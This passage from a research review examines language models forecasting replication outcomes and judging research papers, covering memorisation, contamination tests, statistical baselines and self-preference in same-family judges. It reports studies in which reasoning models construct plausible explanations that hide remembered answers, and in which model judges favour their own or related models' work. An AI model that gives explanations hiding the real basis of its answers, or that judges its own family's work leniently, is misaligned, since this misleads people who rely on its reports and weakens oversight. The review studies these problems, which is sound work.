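| Simulated participants (Mistral), Saynova and colleagues | 11 | 64% | F1 0.77 | 0.78 | 75% right on 24 studies, partly the same | Yes |
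| Software traders, *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* | 30 | 57% | Brier 0.249 | 0.246 | Traded 15 of the same claims | No |
| Challenge Round 1, median | 132 | 52% | 51% right | 52% right | None | No |
| Challenge Round 2, median | 130 | 55% | 63% right | 55% right | None | No |
| Challenge Round 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 teams under 0.25 | 0.25 | None | No |
| GPT-4 on the size of anger effects | 24 | – | Correlation 0.89 | Undefined | 0.87 on the same effects | No |
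| GPT-4 on survey experiments | 476 | – | Correlation 0.85 | Undefined | Pooled experts comparable on megastudies | For some |
| GPT-6 Astra on effects in economics | 862 | – | Median error 0.053 | 0.082 | None | No |
| BrainBench, Luo and colleagues | 200 | 50% | 81.4% right | 50% right | 63.4% right on the same items | No sign of it |

No row of the table has a language model and people forecasting replication for the same set of claims. BrainBench and the anger experiment gave models and people the same items, but neither had them predict whether a finding would replicate. The random forest and the software traders forecast replications that people had also forecast, but they aren't language models. In the Many Labs 2 comparison, the studies overlap only partly. The project had 28 studies, so the 24 in the markets and the 14 that Saynova and colleagues started from must share at least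 10, but the markets used a stricter definition of success (a p-value below 0.001).

Human forecasts should exist for many of the claims in the first two rounds of the Challenge, because SCORE's human teams covered about 3,000 papers. The Center for Open Science reports that the top models in Round 2 compared favourably with earlier efforts, but these were the best of up to 45 entries, and a typical entry would compare less well.

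Comparing forecasters on the same claims matters because some sets are easier than others. Altmejd and colleagues report that prediction markets were right on 68% of one set of psychology studies and 61% of a set from economics, and that adding two later projects brought the overall figure to 73%. A shared set also makes small differences easier to detect. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. On events after the training cutoffs, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 and Opus 4.6 had 0.192, with overlapping 95% intervals. The difference of 0.009 was still distinguishable from zero because both models had answered the same questions.

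### What memory alone can score

Suppose a model has read the outcomes of 30% of the claims in a test and flips a coin for the rest. It gets 30% right from memory and another 35% by luck, so its accuracy is 65% without any judgement.

Memory improves the other scores even more. Let $m$ be the share of outcomes that the model remembers, and suppose it answers 1 or 0 for those and 0.5 for everything else. If it remembers successes and failures equally often, then

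$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1-m}{4}, \qquad \text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{(1-m)^2}{2} .$$

With $m = 0.3$, the AUC is 0.755, about the same as that of SCORE's human teams. The Brier score is 0.175, below the 0.20 that the Challenge's organisers set as their target. Remembering slightly more than a fifth of the outcomes would be enough to meet that target.

Inferring how much a model remembered from its score is harder. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which tests models that read central-bank statements, points out that comparing a score with chance assumes the model guesses at random when it hasn't seen the outcome. If 60% of claims replicate and the model answers "will replicate" whenever it has no memory of the outcome, it needs to remember only 12.5% of the outcomes to reach 65% accuracy.

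A model can learn outcomes from its training or from the material it receives with the question. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that cleaning the test data does not remove outcomes already in the model's weights. Cleaning the inputs is also difficult. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched the web for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, probably because the search engine ranks old pages using what became important later. A search for an old psychology paper could be skewed in the same way if the paper became famous for failing to replicate.

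The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a test that asks in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester could know the answer in 2025 only if it was no. In one published benchmark, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a similar reason. In the replications of 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, the sample size could also reveal part of the result. The replicators collected more data only if their first results were not significant, so a forecaster who saw an enlarged final sample would know that the first stage had failed.

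### Testing for contamination

The safest test uses outcomes that nobody has published when the model answers, as the Challenge did. Outcomes published after the model's training are nearly as good, but developers don't guarantee that a model was trained on nothing later than its stated knowledge cutoff, which they publish to tell users when answers may be out of date. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. The answer may have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff or using the model's release date, after which its weights normally don't change.

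A researcher can also compare a model's accuracy on outcomes from before and after its training cutoff. A sharp drop suggests that the model remembered the earlier outcomes, unless the later questions are harder. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by comparing models with different cutoffs on the same questions. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was in September, scored 0.204. On questions too recent for either model, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

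Li, Li and Cong found no such drop on Polymarket questions. Their Claude models scored slightly worse on events before the cutoff than on later ones. However, heavily traded questions were no harder than obscure ones before the cutoff but were harder after it, as one would expect if models mainly remember events that many people wrote about. By that reasoning, models are more likely to remember a famous failure from Many Labs 2 than the result for one of SCORE's less prominent claims. Before-and-after comparisons are also hard to interpret for replications, which tend to appear in large batches that differ in field and base rate. Prediction-market prices could help show whether two batches were equally difficult.

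Other tests look for memorised text. Luo and colleagues measured a language model's perplexity on each BrainBench passage, meaning how poorly the model predicted the text, and compared it with how far the compression program zlib could shrink the passage. Zlib uses only repetition within the passage, so if a passage compresses poorly but the model predicts it well, the model has probably memorised it. They found this pattern in the Gettysburg Address but not in BrainBench.

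That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because for models whose training data are public, the ratios overlapped heavily between scientific articles that were in the training set and passages that were not. The method can therefore detect a memorised famous speech but may miss an article that appeared only once in the training data. Better evidence against memorisation is that the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated as preprints, than on later ones. For replications, a search for memorised text also can't rule out that a model learned from a textbook or a blog that a study failed to replicate, without being trained on the replication report.

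The most direct test for memory is to ask the model for an outcome while withholding the information it would need to judge. *Reading or Remembering?* describes probes that supply only a date and ask about an outcome. The equivalent for replication would be to supply only a paper's title and authors. A model that does as well with the title as with the whole paper probably isn't using the paper. It could still be guessing from the topic or the authors' reputation, so researchers should ask the same question about claims with unpublished outcomes, where memory can't help. The GPT-4o example suggests that a model's denial is weak evidence that it doesn't know an outcome.

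Small test sets limit all these methods. A model that remembers 30% of the outcomes and guesses the rest at random would score 65% on average, compared with 50% for a coin flip, but with 41 claims the 95% margin of error is about 15 points. With the 14 studies from Many Labs 2, it is about 26 points.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If models could ignore their knowledge of later events when told to, researchers could test them on any past replication. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested this idea with nine models on 477 questions from Metaculus forecasting tournaments. The answers to 201 questions predated every model's knowledge cutoff, and the answers to the other 276 came after every cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups.

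The models' Brier scores averaged 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, apparently without the instruction. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. Differences in difficulty can't account for much of it, because human forecasters scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning didn't solve the problem, which rarely showed in what they wrote. With the instruction in place, about 98% of the explanations didn't refer to later events, yet the advantage on older questions remained. The three models trained specifically to reason referred to later events slightly less often but kept a larger advantage, 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the others. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that these models construct a plausible argument for an answer they already have. A model may therefore know about a replication even if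 its explanation doesn't mention it.

The same failure could badly distort a replication test. The model that remembers 30% of outcomes has a Brier score of 0.175, compared with 0.25 for always guessing 50%. If the instruction removed 48% of that advantage, the model would score 0.21, still better than the prediction markets did on 70 real replications. The true effect could be larger or smaller. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, which would give scores of 0.24 and 0.20. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the gap it closes for replications.

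### SCORE outcomes after April 2026

SCORE's outcomes have been public since April 2026, and the Center for Open Science has released the programme's data and code. A model trained after that date may have seen the outcomes, and an older model with web access could look them up, so they are no longer a clean test of either.

Older models are still usable if their weights haven't changed and they have no search tool. The safest choice is a model released before October 2025, because the Challenge organisers gave teams the Round 1 outcomes before their general release.

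Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may appear to match human forecasters because their forecasts were in its training data. This could happen with SCORE, whose human forecasts have been released. If someone replicates one of SCORE's untested claims in 2027, the outcome will be new, but a model trained after the release may have been trained on the experts' predictions. Comparing the model's accuracy with the experts' would then be partly circular.

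### How much a constant answer explains

A model may know roughly how often an outcome occurs even if it remembers no individual outcomes. On Polymarket events after the training cutoffs, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, about 0.06 better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. But always forecasting the actual rate of occurrence would have scored 0.216, so roughly half of that improvement was possible without information about any particular question. The smallest model, Qwen 7B, scored 0.234, which is better than always answering 0.5 but worse than always forecasting the actual rate.

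The choice of baseline also changes how good the random forest looks. Altmejd and colleagues took 90% as a plausible ceiling for accuracy, since even a replication of a real effect can fail by chance. By their calculation, an accuracy of 69% is 48% of the way from a coin flip's 50% to that ceiling. It is 36% of the way if the baseline is instead 57%, the accuracy of always predicting failure.

A model can adjust its constant answer for each field. *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021), from the blog Replication Index, puts the success rate of social psychology replications at 25%, so always predicting failure there would be right 75% of the time. A language model's training data presumably includes a lot about the field's replication problems. That knowledge is legitimate to use, but it can't separate good social psychology studies from bad ones, and it may not carry over to new material.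 For example, Vu and Faridani's estimates favour experimental economics over psychology, yet economics had the lowest replication rate of any field in SCORE.

### A forecast from the p-value

The comparison that matters most for a language model is with a rule that uses only the p-value, the sample size and the field. Vu and Faridani have built the most careful version. They measure each effect in units of its standard error, $z$, and estimate how the true values of $z$ are spread across a field. For this they use only the original studies, and they correct for journals' preference for significant results. The forecast for a finding with a given p-value is then

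$$r(p) = \frac{\int \Pr(\text{success}\mid z)\,\varphi(c_p - z)\,\pi(z)\,dz}{\int \varphi(c_p - z)\,\pi(z)\,dz} ,$$

where $c_p$ is the value of $z$ that corresponds to the p-value (1.96 for 0.05), $\varphi$ is the bell curve and $\pi(z)$ is the spread of true effects, made symmetric around zero. In words, the formula asks which true effects could have produced this p-value and averages their chances of success.

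Suppose half of the effects that a field studies are real, with a true $z$ of 2.8 in one direction or the other, and the other half are absent. A replication the same size as the original study then has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and 71% of findings with a p-value of 0.05 reflect one. An absent effect has a 2.5% chance of replicating in the original direction, so the forecast for such a finding is 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.025, or 0.57. In a field where only one effect in five is real, the same p-value gives a forecast of 0.32. A replication with four times as many participants would almost always detect a real effect, which raises the first forecast from 0.57 to 0.71.

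The real estimates are lower. If a replication uses the same sample size as the original study, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has an estimated chance of replicating of 0.25 in experimental economics, 0.22 in psychology and 0.10 in the social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Even at a p-value of 0.005, the estimates are only 0.46, 0.44 and 0.33.

On the 70 studies that also had prediction markets, the rule did about as well as the markets overall. It did better in economics and worse in social science, but neither field had more than 21 studies, so both differences may be due to chance. Its forecasts were consistent with perfect calibration. The rule doesn't use any description of the study, so its forecasts can't come from memory of how the replication turned out.

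A much cruder rule also does well. Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021) found that the markets on the first large psychology project did not significantly outperform always betting on failure, and suggested ignoring p-values above 0.005. That cut-off later matched the markets' accuracy on 103 findings.

Knowing a study's discipline may add little once a model has the other statistics. When Altmejd and colleagues removed the discipline labels from their random forest, its accuracy hardly changed. The disciplines differ in ways that the remaining variables already capture. Social psychology had smaller original effects than cognitive psychology (correlations of 0.33 against 0.47) and tested interactions more often (44% of studies against 27%).

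### The missing ablation

An ablation removes one input at a time and measures how much less accurate the forecasts become. The closest published examples predate the use of large language models for this task. The news site Inverse reports that Yang and colleagues' classifier was 74% accurate using text and 72% accurate using statistics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Herzenstein and colleagues came closer to an ablation because they added text to metadata that already included the p-value, sample size and discipline. This raised the AUC by only 0.03.

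For 99 of the studies, the classifier's predictions had a correlation with prediction-market prices of 0.51 when it used metadata alone and 0.61 when it also used the study's text. The text therefore seems to contain some of what experts respond to when they read a paper, though experts can share a mistaken impression.

For a language model, the ablation would need several forecasts for each claim, all made before anyone publishes the outcome:

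- the statistical rule's forecast, from the p-value, the planned sample size and the field
- the model's forecast from those same numbers alone
- its forecast from the paper with every statistic removed
- its forecast from the complete paper

If the model does no better with the complete paper than with the numbers alone, the text isn't helping. If it does well without the statistics, it is using information that the rule lacks, or has inferred the statistics from how the results are described. The final step is to combine the rule's forecast with the model's forecast from the complete paper and check whether the combination is more accurate than the rule alone on new claims. A model that is less accurate than the rule could still improve the rule's forecast if it makes different mistakes.

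A researcher could also edit a single paper and see how the forecast changes. In the invented exam study, changing the p-value from 0.03 to 0.0003 should raise the forecast considerably. If the forecast stays the same when all the students are moved to the same exam hour, or when volunteers replace random assignment, the model is probably relying on the p-value. Such edits show which details change the forecast, but not whether those changes make it more accurate.

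No ablation of this kind appears to exist for a language model's replication forecasts. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* doesn't include one either. Reviewers on PREreview criticised it for not comparing the markets with the team's own conventional models, which used the same 41 features.

The Challenge should supply most of the necessary data once the teams publish their scores. The main obstacle is the small number of claims. Suppose half of the claims replicate, all forecasts are well calibrated, and adding a language model improves the rule's Brier score from 0.216 to 0.20. Detecting that improvement with 80% probability would take roughly 400 claims. Detecting one as small as Herzenstein and colleagues found would take about 750. The three rounds scored 303 claims in total. If the same method had forecast all of them, there would be about a 70% chance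 of detecting the larger improvement and a 40% chance of detecting the smaller one.

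## When the same model family writes and judges: the experiments

People wrote the papers in every replication test described so far. Language models now write research papers too, and the model judging a paper may be from the same family as the one that wrote it, meaning that one developer made both from shared training data, methods or a common base model. The judge might then rate its family's work above equally good work from others, a bias researchers call self-preference. It might also make the same errors as the writer and so miss them in the paper. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from news summaries and exam questions, and only a few experiments involve research.

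### Summaries of the news

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human summaries. They showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person, without saying who wrote which, and asked either which was better or which the model had written. The order of the two summaries often changed the answer (in 25% of cases for GPT-4 and 89% for Llama 2), so they asked every question in both orders and averaged the results.

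GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. All three models preferred their own summaries, most strongly when a human had written the alternative. Nobody had rated which summaries were better, but comparing two models' preferences gives a partial check for bias. If GPT-4 gave its own summaries an average preference of 0.7 over GPT-3.5's, and both models judged by the same standard, GPT-3.5 should give its own summaries 0.3. In the experiment, such pairs of scores added up to more than 1, so at least one model in each pair overrated its own summaries.

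A model could prefer its own summaries without recognising them. If it favours short summaries, it will write short ones and then prefer them. To test whether recognition matters, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. Accuracy rose above 90% with 500 training articles, and the better the models recognised their own summaries, the more they preferred them. The researchers also labelled summaries with their authors, sometimes falsely. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label on one of the two news collections, but the labels made no clear difference on the other.

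Later work found a stronger effect of labels. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, so that writing style could not affect the scores. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know whose selection they were scoring. When the selections were equally good, the label "self" raised scores and "other" lowered them, regardless of who had made the selection. A judge that is fair to anonymous papers may therefore become biased once it is told who wrote them.

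### Bias or better answers?

A model that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate, because their answers were better. But when a model's own answer was wrong, stronger models were more biased towards it than weaker models were. For tasks without an answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's score for its own answer with a "gold" judgement from a panel of other language models.

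Both methods can still mistake poor judgement for bias. A model that gets a question wrong is often bad at marking answers to it, and may vote for a wrong answer whichever model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by taking questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and replacing the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse. If a judge votes for its own wrong answer 50% of the time and for the other model's wrong answer 45% of the time, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference.

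They reran the methods of four earlier studies, including the news summaries, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, but the results differed widely between judges and tasks, as these examples show.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
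| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | 67% | −18 |
| GPT-3.5, news summaries | 47% | 69% | −22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 28% | 30% | −2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, general knowledge | 54% | 51% | +3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62% | 43% | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65% | 42% | +23 |

The 2024 result for news summaries does not hold under this control. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for a poor summary of their own than for another model's. However, GPT-5, which is from the same developer, decided which summaries were worse. If it judged GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 too leniently, it would have marked only their clearly bad summaries as worse, and GPT-4 may have voted against those for their quality alone.

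Some self-preference remains, and on general-knowledge questions it grows with model size. Among Qwen2.5 models, it rose at every step from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Large models make fewer mistakes, so the figure for the largest one is based on only 50 questions. Still, anyone choosing a model to judge research would probably pick a large one, and the small average effect may be a poor guide to that model's self-preference.

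These tests concern a model judging its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists studies in which judges also preferred answers from other models in their family, including one study that adjusted for answer quality. It also cites work linking self-preference to a text's perplexity for the judge. Models with similar training should assign low perplexity to similar texts, which could explain why the preference extends to the rest of the family. A judge with this bias would tend to favour research claims that its family was likely to produce.

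### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Even an impartial judge will miss a mistake that it would have made itself. Researchers estimate how often this happens by checking whether two models get the same questions wrong. Simple agreement is misleading because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure called error consistency. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies, then

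$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2) .$$

This has the same form as Cohen's kappa. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would match on 82% of questions by chance, and their $k$ would be 0.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 70 and both are wrong on 10, so the observed share of questions on which they are both right or both wrong is 0.80. Unrelated models with the same accuracy would, on average, both be right on 64 and both be wrong on only 4, so the expected share is 0.68. This gives $k = (0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.12/0.32$, or about 0.38.

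Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ. Goel and colleagues therefore count only identical answers. In the example, if the models chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 10 questions, their agreement is 0.76. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3, or 0.653, because there are three wrong options to choose from. The score is then 0.31. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the models' confidence. It replaces the observed agreement with

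$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o) ,$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$ on question $x$. Chance agreement changes in the same way, with the average probability of the correct option in place of accuracy.

They then tested whether this similarity affects marking. Nine models, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 exam questions. Models more similar to the judge received higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after controlling for accuracy the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

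For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% for Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B's actual accuracy was 41% and Llama 3.1 70B's was 51%, so the judge overrated both models and ranked them in the wrong order. This could happen without favouritism, because a judge with no answer key compares each answer with the one it would give, and so marks shared mistakes as correct.

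In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared mistakes across many more models. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of the excess may come from the questions rather than the models' training, because exam writers include tempting wrong options, which people who don't know the answer also tend to pick.

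Having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, where sharing a base architecture added another 8. On the first leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with 5 or 6 points more agreement, a larger difference than having the same developer made. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. A judge from another company is therefore not independent of the model it judges, particularly if both are accurate.

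Kim and colleagues also used each company's best model as a judge. These judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those in their own family, and underrated stronger ones. A judge can't give credit for a correct answer that it classifies as wrong, which would be a handicap in judging new research.

Exam questions have known answers and usually concern settled facts. The nearest comparable result for research is from BrainBench, the test with altered neuroscience abstracts, where the same items tended to be difficult for different models.

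### The AI Scientist's reviewer

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that proposes ideas in machine learning, writes and runs the code, writes a paper about the results and then reviews it. GPT-4o reviewed each paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It wrote five reviews and merged them into one.

The developers validated the reviewer against accept-or-reject decisions on 500 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2022. They did not check whether the papers' results held up. The reviewer matched the conference's decisions 65% of the time when accepted and rejected papers counted equally, compared with 66% for humans in an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions. The reviewer accepted 31% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the second NeurIPS committee accepted 17% of those the first had rejected.

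The developers also report that the reviewer's scores correlated at 0.18 with the average human score, while pairs of human reviewers correlated at 0.14. They conclude that the model agrees with the average reviewer better than reviewers agree with each other. That comparison favours the model, because an average contains less noise than a single score. If each paper had three human reviews, a fourth human reviewer's scores should correlate with their average at about 0.21.

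The reviewer then scored the system's own papers, which four models had written. Accepted NeurIPS papers average about 6. Papers by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged between 3.4 and 4.1 across three topics, and papers by GPT-4o between 2.9 and 3.7. The reviewer therefore did not rank its own model's papers first, since Claude's scored higher on every topic. The developers also ranked Claude's papers above GPT-4o's when they read them. The reviewer might still have scored GPT-4o's papers too high, but there were no independent scores to check this.

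In one case, Claude wrote a paper about a method for generating simple images, and one component of the method did effectively nothing. The reviewer, a model from a different family, rejected the paper but only asked for more detail about that component. The paper also described an error that rose from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", and the reviewer did not object. Using a reviewer from a different family was not enough on its own to catch the mistake.

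A reviewer can also be too harsh to be informative. In an independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), the AI Scientist's reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers the system produced. Those recommendations may all have been right, but they don't show which of the seven papers were better.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version whose reviewer is OpenAI's o4-mini. Its balanced accuracy was 69% on ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. The small drop suggests that memory contributed little to its accuracy. But the reviewer accepted 45% of the papers that ICLR had rejected in the earlier period and 52% of those rejected in 2025. In a smaller test, encouraging it to accept when uncertain raised the 45% figure to 88%, and encouraging it to reject when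 uncertain lowered it to 18%. That a paper "passed" such a reviewer therefore means little unless the prompt is also reported.

Scores also depended on the reviewer. o4-mini's average scores were 0.7 to 1.0 points lower than GPT-4o's for what appear to be the same papers on one of the 2024 topics. Both reviewers ranked the four writing models in the same order.

In the newer system, OpenAI models propose the ideas and write the papers, Claude writes the code, and an OpenAI model reviews the papers. Yamada and colleagues use the reviewer's scores as evidence that newer models produce better papers. That may well be true, but if newer models also write more like the reviewer, self-preference could account for part of the rise in scores.

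As an outside check, the researchers sent three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. The workshop's reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-written but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, as first reported in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025). Those scores would have been enough for acceptance at the workshop, which accepts 70% of submissions. The automated reviewer rated all three papers below the main conference's standard. After the researchers adjusted its prompt for a workshop, it rated only the successful paper above the required standard. This result is encouraging, but a random choice of one paper would be right a third of the time. The researchers had also selected the three papers by hand from 37 drafts, so the result is not typical of the system's output.

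### Ideas before and after the experiment

A research idea can look good on paper and fail when someone tries it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by human experts and some by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas beforehand and then scored the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the changes in the average scores.

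| Score | Change for the model's ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the work began, the model's ideas scored clearly higher for expected effectiveness, at 6.00 compared with 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the model's ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The main finding is that the model's lead disappeared. The final difference was small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

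The reviewers were people, so self-preference can't explain the high early scores, but selection may explain part of them. The model generated about 4,000 rough ideas per topic, and an automated tournament picked the most promising. The winners are likely to be overrated, for the same reason that a published effect is likely to shrink in a replication. If the model judging the tournament misses the same flaws as the model that wrote the ideas, it will keep choosing ideas with those flaws.

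The experiment also illustrates a risk of judging research from text alone. Like replication forecasters, the early reviewers had to guess whether an idea would work, and they greatly overrated ideas from one source. The error may be smaller for finished papers, because they contain results and are easier to judge than proposals.

### Model reviewers and machine-written papers

In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers scored machine-written papers well above human-written ones. In comparisons of two papers on the same subject, the machine-written paper won 66% of the time and the human-written one 26%. The reviewers accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. These figures alone don't show bias, because the machine-written papers might have been better. *LLM-REVal* examines that question separately.

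A much larger study of real conferences shows how easily a difference in quality can look like favouritism. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences, using vocabulary to estimate how much of each text a language model had written. At ICLR, model-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point gap looks like favouritism towards model-assisted papers.

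When Sharma and colleagues compared human and model-assisted reviews of the same paper, most of the extra leniency towards model-assisted papers disappeared. The remaining difference was 0.10 points, which could be due to chance. Model-assisted reviews were lenient towards all weak papers, and model-assisted papers were more often weak, making up 6.2% of the papers with the lowest human ratings and 2.2% of those with the highest.

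Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write whole reviews without human help. It rated almost every paper between 6 and 7, regardless of quality. A reviewer like this will seem to favour any group of weak papers. In the study's ICLR data, human reviewers gave ordinary papers an average of 5.12 and model-assisted papers 4.15. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would exceed those averages by 1.38 and 2.35 points, so it would appear to favour model-assisted papers by 0.97 points. GPT-4o's actual difference on ICLR 2025 papers was 0.63 points, and it disappeared among accepted papers.

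The study is good evidence against strong favouritism, but it can't rule out weak favouritism. Each quality group contained only 29 to 173 model-assisted papers. The study also used human ratings to measure quality, so if human reviewers mark papers down for sounding machine-written, a model that ignores the style will look too lenient. The detection method doesn't identify which model wrote a text, so the study provides little evidence about favouritism within model families.

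Newer models also score papers higher than human reviewers do. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers gave ICLR 2026 papers an average of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and Llama and Qwen models gave 7.9. The scores are still somewhat informative. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested three current models on 300 papers from the same conference. All three rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none reproduced the human distinction between ordinary accepted papers and those chosen for a talk.

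Model reviewers agree with each other much more than with people. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. Pairs of human reviewers in the 2024 study had a similarly low correlation of 0.14, so the unusual result is how closely the models agree. They may be detecting something people miss, or making the same mistakes. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports almost the same agreement, 0.48, at a conference for machine-written papers, where the reviewers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

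Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI review scores predicted acceptance for 8,015 papers that had both. Average human scores had an AUC of 0.82 and average AI scores 0.71. Human scores did better partly because decision-makers read them before deciding, and because most papers have more human reviews than AI ones to average. Acceptance is also a poor measure of whether findings are true, since model reviewers have accepted fabricated papers and human committees regularly accept findings that later fail to replicate.

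No study appears to have tested self-preference against replication outcomes. The experiments above measure it against answer keys, other models' votes, human ratings or conference decisions. A direct test would take claims from papers written by several model families, have every family forecast whether each claim will replicate, and then run the replications on new data. Machine learning would be a practical field to start with, because its experiments run entirely on computers and the newer AI Scientist produces a paper in anywhere from several hours to a little over 15.

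## What shared errors do to a score, and which checks help

The concern that shared errors make a judge's scores less informative hasn't been tested directly against replication outcomes, so it rests on an argument. A model that writes a paper can check its draft and remove the faults it notices, so most of the remaining faults are ones it doesn't notice. Kim and colleagues found that models from one developer share more of their mistakes, so a judge from the same family will tend to overlook those faults too. The judge is therefore weakest at detecting the faults that the paper is most likely to contain.

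### A thousand claims

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 papers with one claim each, and half of the claims would replicate. This base rate is realistic, since 49.3% of papers replicated in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*. Call the claims that would replicate good and the others bad. The judge passes 80% of the good claims and 30% of the bad ones, so it passes 400 good and 150 bad claims, and 73% of the claims it passes are good. In general, if $b$ is the base rate and the judge passes a share $t$ of good claims and a share $f$ of bad ones,

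$$\text{share of passed claims that are good} = \frac{bt}{bt+(1-b)f} .$$

If models from the judge's own family wrote the papers, shared blind spots might raise $f$ from 30% to 60%. A paper that passed would then have a 57% chance of replicating, only slightly above the reader's initial estimate of 50%.

A second judge can help if a claim must pass both.

| Judges | Good claims passed | Bad claims passed | Share good |
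|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 400 | 150 | 73% |
| One judge with shared blind spots | 400 | 300 | 57% |
| Two independent judges | 320 | 45 | 88% |
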